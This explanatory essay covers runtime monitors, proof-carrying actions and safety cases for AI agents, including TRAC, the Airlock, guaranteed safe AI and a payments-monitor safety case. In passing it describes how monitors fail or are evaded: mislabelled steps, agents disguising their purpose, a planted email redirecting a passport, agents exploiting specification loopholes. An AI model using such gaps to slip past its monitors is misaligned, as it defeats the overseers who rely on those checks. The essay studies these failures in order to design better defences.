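Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC is sound if the labels are perfect. When it reports that a rule is "violated" or "satisfied", no continuation can make that verdict wrong. TRAC may stay undecided when the outcome is already settled, but they cite earlier work arguing that this rarely happens with real rules.

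Suppose the language model mistakes the manager's reply at step 3 for an approval. R becomes "true", TRAC reports "satisfied", and the payment at step 4 raises no alarm. The program has applied the rule correctly to the labels it received, so the theorem still holds. But nobody has proved that the labels are right, because "approval", like "fraud", has no exact definition to prove them against.

Somebody also has to write the formula. Language models can draft it from English, as Ferrando suggests in *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025), but the draft needs checking like any other AI-written specification, down to details such as what a label means. In its experiments, TRAC restarted a rule after each final verdict to count repeated violations. If "approve" means that an approval arrives at this step, the restarted rule would flag a properly approved payment made one step after the approval, so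 the label has to mean that an approval is in force.

### Compared with judges that read the whole record

Alamdari and colleagues had language-model agents carry out tasks in three simulated environments, with instructions to follow certain rules.

| Environment | Task | One of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| IPC-Trucks | deliver 20 packages by truck | deliver package 2 before package 1 |
| TextWorld | cook a meal in a text game | take the knife only if you cut something with it within four steps |
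| ScienceWorld | do an experiment with a thermometer | measure substance B's temperature before you put it in a box |

They then compared two ways of finding the violations in the records. In the first, a language model acted as a judge and read the whole record and the rules in English. In the second, TRAC used a language model as the labeller. TRAC had the highest F1 scores, and even with a small labeller it beat the largest judge models. Giving the judges perfect labels for every step did not reliably help them, which means that much of their difficulty lay in applying the rules over time, not in reading individual steps.

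The comparison favours TRAC in one respect, because the answer key came from TRAC's own rule checker, run on perfect labels that ordinary code had extracted from the simulators. A judge that read an English rule differently from the formula was marked wrong, even if its reading was reasonable.

A second experiment avoids most of this problem. The researchers generated random records with steps such as a red oval next to a deer, and asked models whether event A occurred and event B followed at some later step. Smaller models began to fail when A and B were about ten steps apart, and fell nearly to chance as the gap grew. Frontier models stayed accurate with gaps of up to 1,000 steps, but they got worse with distance when the rule was a tree of 16 alternative sequences. Accuracy also fell as the researchers added more rules or put more details in each step. Stating the rule more precisely,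 or adding the LTL formula, did not reliably help.

The models in this experiment had no tools. A current agent could write a short script to check the order of events, which might remove most of the difficulty. But the script would do the job of TRAC's rule checker, and someone would have to check the script.

### Predicting violations and intervening

Some rules require intervention before the last moment. Once an agent has picked up the knife, it can break the knife rule just by doing other things for four steps, so blocking a single action may not help.

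An extended version of TRAC estimates this risk by sampling. It generates several possible continuations, applies the rule to each, and counts the share that violate it within the next three steps. If the share is too high, TRAC intervenes in one of three ways:

- It draws five candidate actions and picks the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- It adds whatever remains of the rule, in plain English, to the agent's prompt.
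- It takes the next action from a copy of the model that has instructions only to follow the rules, not to do the task.

At least one of these methods reduced violations in every combination of model and environment, without a significant loss in task performance. No method was best everywhere, so an operator would have to test which one suits a given agent. The soundness theorem does not cover the predictions, because a violation may be missing from the sampled continuations.

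### How label errors add up

Alamdari and colleagues also measured how often the labels were right.

| Labeller | IPC-Trucks | TextWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 77% | 87% | 98% |
| Five other models | 78–79% | 98–99% | 98–99% |

They describe language models as highly effective labellers, which is fair for two of the environments but not for the trucks. Even 98% is less impressive than it sounds if the record is long. If each step has one label and the errors are independent, the chance that a 50-step record contains no error is

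0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

The payment rule needs two labels per step, which lowers the chance of an error-free record to 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. Even with one label per step, the labeller would have to be right about 99.9% of the time for that chance to reach 95%.

However, an error matters only if it changes the verdict. At 78% accuracy, a 50-step record would be free of errors only about four times in a million, yet TRAC still outperformed the judges on the trucks. If a manager has actually approved a payment, no later labelling error can affect R. Missed labels are also less likely to hide a violation when an agent breaks a rule repeatedly. If the labeller overlooks each forbidden action with a probability of 2%, it overlooks five in a row only about three times in a billion.

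Other records are much more sensitive to labeling errors. Suppose that nobody ever approves the invoice and the assistant pays it at step 40. A single false "approve" label in those 40 steps would stop the rule from flagging the payment. If each step independently has a 2% chance of getting a false "approve" label, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%.

These figures all assume independent errors, but a labeller that misreads a phrase once will probably misread it again. In the extreme case, the labels in each record are either all right or all wrong. If average accuracy stayed at 98%, the share of records without errors would then rise from 36% to 98%, but the labeller would also overlook all five forbidden actions 2% of the time instead of three times in a billion. The truck results suggest that different models can share errors too, since all six had nearly the same accuracy,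 possibly because the labelling prompt showed them a single action, while some of the truck rules depend on what earlier actions left in the truck.

Correlation also limits the benefit of asking again. If three labels per question were independent, a majority vote would leave 94% of 50-step records free of errors. Language models sometimes change their verdicts when asked again, as auto mode's classifier did, but not often enough to make the three labels independent.

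A better remedy is to leave less for the model to read. The software that makes payments can record each one, so the monitor can detect "pay" without a language model. If the manager has to approve invoices by pressing a button, it can detect "approve" without one too. A monitor for R could then have a proof as complete as the one for the file rule, although the manager could no longer approve a payment in an ordinary email.

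### Evidence that a small program can check

TRAC's program uses the labels it receives without checking them. In some cases, a monitor can instead require the reasoner to supply evidence, called a certificate, that lets the monitor check the answer without trusting the reasoner. For example, finding two factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051 with one multiplication. The searcher can be large, opaque or even dishonest, because a wrong answer fails the check. The AI-written proofs about software libraries are also certificates.

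In 1997, Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, applied the idea to programs from untrusted sources:

1. The host computer publishes a safety policy, for instance that a program may read only certain parts of memory.
2. The program's author computes a formula from the code. If the formula is provable, the program obeys the policy.
3. The author proves the formula and attaches the proof to the program.
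4. The host computes the formula again from the code it received, and checks that the attached proof establishes it.

If somebody alters the code or the proof in transit, the check normally fails, and if it still passes, the altered program is also safe. The host therefore doesn't need to know who wrote the program.

In an earlier experiment, *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) used this method for packet filters, small programs that select network traffic inside an operating system's kernel. Checking a filter's proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filter then ran without further checks. The main difficulty was producing the proofs, and AI has since made that much easier.

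*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents write checkers and proofs that the checkers are correct, on the assumption that any agent may be mistaken or try to cheat. A checker may reject a valid certificate, which makes it less useful but not unsound. People still have to review the specifications, and the trusted computing base includes the proof tools, the compilers and the code that reads input files.

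### Proofs for each action of an agent

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires an AI agent to attach a Lean proof to every action. A program called the Airlock works out what the agent has to prove, checks the proof, and only then carries out the action. In the paper's example, a travel agency's agent booking a trip for a family may spend at most 2,000 euros, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10.

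Suppose the agent has spent 900 euros and wants to make a booking that may cost up to 600. It has to prove that

900 + *c* ≤ 2,000 for every charge *c* ≤ 600

which is easy. When a planted email tells the agent to send the passport to a stranger, the agent can't prove that the stranger is an approved recipient, so the Airlock refuses. It does not need to detect that the email was an attack.

The hotel condition is different because no formula defines a good hotel. Instead, the family and the agency agree in advance on a language model and a prompt, and accept the model's rating as final. The Airlock records the rating, so the agent cannot keep asking until it gets a better one. The proof shows that the recorded rating is at least 7, but not that the family will like the hotel. Ciliberto and colleagues also have to assume that their models of the tools are accurate, for instance that a booking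 service never charges more than the agreed maximum.

*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes a related system in which a verifier can check short cryptographic certificates without repeating the agent's computation or inspecting all of its private data.

*AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (Gopinath, November 2026) proposes checking proofs at runtime across whole teams of agents. Agents may propose any change, but it takes effect only if the required parties agree and the result satisfies a fixed condition called the guardrail. A team can be a member of a larger team. By a theorem checked in Lean, the whole hierarchy meets its top-level specification if every component and every connection between components meets its local requirements.

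One of Gopinath's examples shows how much then depends on the guardrail. Two agents share a budget of 10, and their supervisor never signs off on a total above 5. The first agent spends 2. The supervisor signs and lets the second agent act alone. The second agent spends 6. The total of 8 is within the guardrail, so the change goes through, although the supervisor would have refused to sign it.

Gopinath has not yet built the distributed system, in which separate copies of Lean would exchange evidence. Its developers would have to prove that the software matches the mathematical model and that no covered action can bypass the checks. The safety conditions do not ensure that the agents do anything useful. Lean has checked an example of a component that satisfies the conditions but can never act.

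### Which judgements have a certificate

A judgement can have a certificate if the claim is exact and a program can check the evidence for it. Two examples are "this payment is within the budget" and "this input breaks the network's property". TRAC's verdicts also qualify, if the labels are taken as given, because TRAC reports the steps at which the rule changed and anyone can repeat the rewriting. For the unapproved payment, the evidence is step 4, where "pay" is true and "approve" is false.

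A small program cannot fully check the claim "The manager's reply is an approval." The monitor could require the language model to quote the words that express the approval. The program could then confirm that those words appear in the record and came from the manager's account, which would catch an invented approval. But it couldn't confirm that "looks right to me" was meant as permission to pay. A claim that a message does not help a fraud is even harder to check, because there are no words to quote.

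*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends independent checks of a model's output "wherever correctness can be formally specified". It also warns that perception errors carry over into the symbols a formal checker receives. TRAC's labels have the same problem, but with text as the input instead of data from cameras and other sensors.

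### A temporal monitor and a content monitor together

A second monitor that reads the original content can catch some of the errors in the labels. In *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, Ferrando (2026) tested such a pair of monitors on an agent that responds to computer incidents. The agent can send a report to an outside address or apply a fix that may destroy data.

The temporal monitor allows the fix only if somebody has approved it within the last six steps and the agent has saved a backup within the last three. It also blocks any report labeled "secret", but it receives only yes-or-no labels, not the text. The content monitor reads the report and its destination. It blocks reports to unapproved addresses and reports that contain a marker for a secret key, but it has no record of approvals or backups.

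Ferrando ran seven prepared workflows with 34 requests, of which six were unsafe.

| Unsafe request | Number | Temporal monitor alone | Content monitor alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| fix without approval | 1 | blocks | misses |
| fix with an outdated approval | 1 | blocks | misses |
| report to an unapproved address | 1 | misses | blocks |
| secret report with the right label | 2 | blocks | blocks |
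| secret report with the label "not secret" | 1 | misses | blocks |

Each monitor alone let two unsafe requests through. Together they blocked all six unsafe requests and none of the 28 safe ones. The last row shows a labelling error like the one at step 3 of the invoice example. The temporal monitor applied its rule correctly to a false label, and the content monitor caught the report because it did not depend on that label.

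Ferrando designed the workflows to include cases that each monitor would miss, so the perfect score doesn't predict how well the pair would do in ordinary use. The test used no language model. The content monitor was a short program that searched for one fixed string, so it would have missed a secret in any other form. A language model could replace it and recognise more kinds of secrets, but it would also miss some.

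In another test, an outside report required an approval for the same incident. When Ferrando removed the incident numbers from the temporal monitor's input, an approval for incident A followed by a report on incident B looked the same as an approval and a report for A, so the monitors let the report through. When the temporal monitor received the reporting requests but not the approvals, it blocked both legitimate reports.

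## Guaranteed safe AI and safety cases: two proposals for high assurance

Ciliberto and colleagues' Airlock requires a travel agency's AI to prove that each booking stays within its contract. Some researchers want to require such proofs for every powerful AI system, and for the laboratories, drones and data centres that an AI could use to do harm. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, call this the only path to controllable AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at any mental task). They reason that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem.

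They would put a "provable contract" in front of every dangerous device. This is secure hardware that lets the device act only after checking a proof that the action meets a formal specification. Without such a proof, a drone would not take off and a graphics processor would not run a program. The checker can be tiny, and they mention one for the proof language Metamath that takes 300 lines of Python.

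A reasoning monitor has to recognise a bad action to stop it, so an agent can get past it by disguising its purpose well enough. With a provable contract, the agent has to prove that its action is safe, and the action is blocked if it can't. A proof checker verifies the proof, so arguments that would sway a language model don't help the agent.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that nothing weaker than proof is enough. They reason that computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a capable adversary may find it. This is true of a completely described finite system, though the shortest proof may be too long for anyone to find. The argument also assumes that the safety property is stated exactly, and the fraud rule is not.

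### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, turned the idea into a more general framework. Wing and Seshia are among the co-authors. A guaranteed safe AI system, by their definition, has a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts:

- The **world model** describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
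- The **safety specification** describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- The **verifier** shows that the AI meets the specification in the world model, with a proof or at least a bound on the probability of failure.

In Wing's formula E, M ⊨ P, the world model is E, the specification is P, and the AI or one of its outputs is M. Katz and colleagues' proofs about ACAS Xu could not rule out collisions because they had no world model.

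Take an AI that controls a battery on a power grid, where the local voltage must stay below 240 volts. A guaranteed safe version could work like this:

1. Engineers write the world model. Each megawatt from the battery raises the voltage by between 0.8 and 1.2 volts.
2. The voltage is now 234. The AI proposes to supply 4 megawatts and attaches a proof that the voltage can reach at most 234 + 4 × 1.2 = 238.8.
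3. The checker accepts the proof, and the battery supplies the power. For 6 megawatts no proof exists, because the voltage might reach 241.2.
4. If the AI offers no valid proof, a simple backup controller takes over.
5. A runtime monitor compares the measured voltage with the world model, and switches to the backup if they disagree.

Step 5 still includes a monitor, but it checks whether the world fits the model, not whether the AI's plan is good. Engineers could also prove once that the AI's controller proposes only safe actions, which would make the separate proofs unnecessary.

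Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety each would provide. Several existing monitors fit on their scale for specifications, which runs from 0 to 7.

| Level | Specification | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Claude Code's auto mode |
| 3 | hand-written in a formal language, for limited properties | Tether |
| 4 | logic at the top, with neural components for some concepts | TRAC |
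| 7 | everything people might want, in all contexts | none |

Under the guaranteed safe AI proposal, a verifier's guarantee counts as strong only if it comes from a proof, a sound bound on the probability of failure, or a search that measures how much it has left uncovered, so ordinary red-teaming does not qualify.

### Proofs about symbols

Engineers who build real systems have objected that a proof is about symbols, not the world. The battery's theorem depends on the 1.2-volt figure, but the grid may respond more strongly on a hot day. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing library, concludes in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the framework only moves the problem, because somebody now has to show that the world model is accurate enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

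Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least writes them down. It can also include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^*n*

For 1,000 steps, this is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand. The formula is correct, but ε has to be estimated from observation, with all the limits of testing, so the real-world guarantee can be no better than that estimate.

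A more serious objection is that nobody has adequate models of biology or of people, and most of the AI risks that worry these researchers involve one or the other. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that an AI able to carry out complicated plans must be able to predict the world well, so if such an AI is possible, good enough world models are too. But a plan can succeed with a less complete model than a proof of safety needs. A fraudster's message succeeds if one recipient falls for it, while a proof would have to cover every recipient. The AI's knowledge may also be spread through its weights, where nobody can audit it.

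Their suggestion for modelling people is more promising. The model lists everything a person might do, without predicting which, and the verifier has to cover every case. For a warehouse robot, the model could allow anyone nearby to run in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. If the robot needs two seconds to stop, it must keep more than six metres away from people. Calculating that distance requires no psychology. But the approach doesn't work for an assistant that writes messages, because a reader might do almost anything in response. If the model allows every reaction, the verifier can prove the assistant safe only if it never writes.

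Keles compares ordinary software to a car to illustrate a similar limit. A database is like the engine, which has a simple, well-defined job. The user interface is like the seat, for which there are guidelines and tastes but no formula.

Where no formula for harm exists, designers can use a proxy that is easier to measure, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that proxies tend to fail once an AI optimises for them. Requiring proofs could make this worse, since an agent that must prove its action meets the specification will search through whatever the specification permits, including harmful actions it should have ruled out.

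### The device that is actually running

A proof also has to be about the machine actually in use. Anyone can check a theorem about a circuit diagram, but that doesn't show that the physical machine matches the diagram, and a customer who uses an AI over the internet can't inspect the machine at all. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by interfering with the hardware.

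Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that detects tampering and erases its own cryptographic keys, so that an altered device can no longer pass as an approved one. This is reasonable in principle, but they want proofs that the sensors would detect every physically possible attack, and they list finding such proofs among the unsolved problems.

### Building only what can be verified

Hatfield-Dodds's other main objection is that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. The proposal's defenders have a good reply, which is that designers need only build systems that can be verified, rather than verify whatever systems already exist. Melo and colleagues answer the argument from Rice's theorem in the same way.

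Tegmark and Omohundro accept that language models look too messy to verify, and expect that powerful systems with proofs will mostly not be neural networks. A network would learn how to do a task, and an AI would then rewrite what the network had learned as ordinary code with a proof. They argue that this need not reduce performance, because the strength of neural networks is in learning how to do a task rather than in carrying it out. ACAS Xu is a small piece of evidence against this, since its designers replaced an explicit table with networks to save memory.

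Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. If it doesn't, people will keep using neural networks for those tasks, and someone will still have to manage the risks. Limiting AI to harmless tools would not help for long either, because a tool becomes an agent when it is put in a short loop that queries it for the next action and then carries that action out.

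Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an AI might not be able to turn all its knowledge into code until it reaches human-level intelligence, which could be too late. They hope a second AI could extract the knowledge by examining the first one's network. Even if this worked for a fraud monitor, the extracted code would be easier to read than the network but would still have no specification to meet.

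### The DNA machine

Both sides use the example of machines that make DNA to order. Tegmark and Omohundro write that these machines should not operate "without a proof of safety", and that AI should only produce biochemical designs that are provably safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds says this asks for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since biologists do not yet know what much of the RNA in the human body does. The critics are right about this version of the proposal, and Dalrymple and colleagues partly agree with them. They note that even a perfect model of physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells.

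Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a much narrower goal, "DNA synthesizers that provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens". An exact rule is possible here. The machine could refuse every order that contains a sequence on a fixed list, or it could make only sequences that carry a regulator's digital signature, which a provable contract could check. A proof for the signature rule has two cases, much like a row of the file rule's table. If the signature is valid the machine runs, and otherwise it doesn't. The world model has to cover the machine but not the human body. It must establish that the machine makes the sequence it was given, and that nobody can operate the chemistry without going through the checker.

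Neither rule guarantees that the DNA is harmless. The list does not cover new pathogens, or old ones that somebody has modified enough. The signature rule leaves the judgement to whoever signs, and those people (or the model that advises them) will sometimes miss harmful DNA. Replacing the fraud rule with a list of approved accounts involves the same trade-off. It would still be worth making, because an attacker could no longer simply avoid the reviewers.

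### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The main research programme on these ideas is Safeguarded AI, run by ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, it has £59 million in funding. It began in 2024 under Dalrymple. Its first aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. Its second was to use that success to help build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that checks such guarantees.

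The programme has since changed course. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that it had stopped selecting a team to train specialised AI because general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities. Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in its updated plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that the £18 million set aside for this work has gone into open-source tools for modelling and proof, and that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

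The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. A firewall is a monitor that can be specified exactly, and even the critics expect proofs to work for such monitors. But the programme attributes its change of aim to AI progress and international politics, not to the critics' arguments.

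Some of their concerns appear in the new plan. Ammann expects trust to depend more and more on the specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the search for proofs, and the programme is funding tools to help people audit these. The plan also describes the open problem of how an outsider can know that a proof "actually pertains to the system in question".

### Safety cases

Dalrymple and colleagues also call for developers to present "a positive safety case", which may use theoretical arguments, tests or both. A safety case, also known as an assurance case, is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks a top claim into sub-claims and gives evidence for each. The evidence can be a proof for one sub-claim and a test result or a manufacturer's guarantee for another. Safety cases are commonly used to certify aircraft, defence systems and infrastructure.

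Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, present a tool that builds and checks safety cases for machines with learned components. One of their two examples is a simplified emergency braking system. The regulator in the example requires the car to stay at least a given distance from the car in front in a given percentage of cases. The car measures that distance with a radar, a laser and a learned camera system, and uses the median of the three readings. The argument divides roughly as follows:

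| Sub-claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The distance is accurate when conditions suit the radar and the laser | manufacturers' guarantees, plus a proof about the median |
| The distance is accurate in other conditions | tests in simulation |
| If the car is too close, the controller brakes fully | proof |
| Full braking slows the car by a given amount | separate tests |
| Together, these keep the car far enough away | proof in Lean |

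The proof about the median uses the fact that the median of three numbers always lies between any two of them, or equals one of the two. If the radar and the laser are both within one metre of the true distance, the median is too, however wrong the camera is. For example, if the true distance is 30 metres, the radar and laser read 29.4 and 30.5, and the camera reads 80, the median is 30.5. The camera therefore needs no guarantee in these conditions. In snow the laser has no guarantee either, so Vin and colleagues concentrate their tests on such conditions.

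As a hypothetical example, suppose conditions suit both sensors in 70% of cases, and 3,000 independent tests in the other 30% find no failure. The 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate in those conditions is then 0.1%. If the other sub-claims hold, the overall bound is 0.3 × 0.1% = 0.03%. The same 3,000 tests spread over all conditions would only support an overall bound of 0.1%. Vin and colleagues report stronger guarantees than they get from testing the whole system with the same amount of computing. Their result depends on the simulator being realistic and the manufacturers' guarantees being true.

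### A sketch for a reasoning monitor

A company that uses a language model to monitor its payments agent could make a similar argument. Its top claim, again with invented figures, might be that at most 1 in 10,000 of the agent's payments over the next three months will be fraudulent.

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. No payment goes out without an "allow" verdict | proof about the program that releases payments |
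| 2. The agent cannot alter the monitor | a kernel with an integrity proof, such as seL4, and a check of its configuration |
| 3. At most 1 in 1,000 proposed payments is fraudulent | audits of past payments |
| 4. The monitor misses at most 5% of frauds like those in its test set | statistical bound from labelled cases |
| 5. The coming frauds will be like those in the test set | attacks by hired testers, and a comparison of recent cases with older ones |

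If all five sub-claims hold, about 1 payment in 20,000 is a fraud that gets through, which is half the permitted rate. The first two can be proved, given the usual assumptions about hardware, and the evidence for the third and fourth comes from counting.

Sub-claim 5 is the weakest because it is about people who have a reason to make it false. The top claim fails once the miss rate exceeds 10%, which would happen if a new kind of fraud that always gets through made up just over 5% of all frauds. Successful frauds would also encourage more attempts, which would undermine sub-claim 3. Better proofs for the first two sub-claims would not help with either problem. The company could do more to support the top claim by capping the size of payments to new accounts or requiring a person to approve them.

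### Arguing for a conclusion already chosen

The main criticism of safety cases is that they invite people to argue for a conclusion they have already chosen. The people who write a safety case usually work for the organisation that wants to release the system. They look for evidence that supports each claim and stop when the argument seems complete. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, and that the people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

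Formal checking removes only some of this bias. ScenicProver combines the probabilities from different kinds of evidence using rules that its developers have proved sound, and it records which evidence supports which guarantee. A reviewer can therefore see which guarantees would no longer hold if one from a manufacturer turned out to be false. But the tool can't reveal hazards or unfavourable tests that its users left out.

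One remedy is to fix the top claim, its threshold and the tests before anyone sees the results. Another is to have the authors list the ways each sub-claim could be false and answer each one. For sub-claim 4, the list would include frauds that the labellers failed to recognise.

An independent reviewer whose job is to refute the argument is probably a stronger safeguard, but the reviewer needs access to the system. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI, including the lack of independent verification of safety claims, and of safety evidence before release. Britain's AI Security Institute still relies on developers to cooperate voluntarily, so it has no guaranteed access to a new model before release.

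Reviewers can also test a top claim directly, without relying on the argument for it. In the payments example, they could examine 30,000 randomly chosen payments that the monitor had allowed. If they found no fraud, the 95% upper bound on the fraud rate among allowed payments would be 1 in 10,000. At one minute per payment, this would take 500 hours, and the result would cover only past months.
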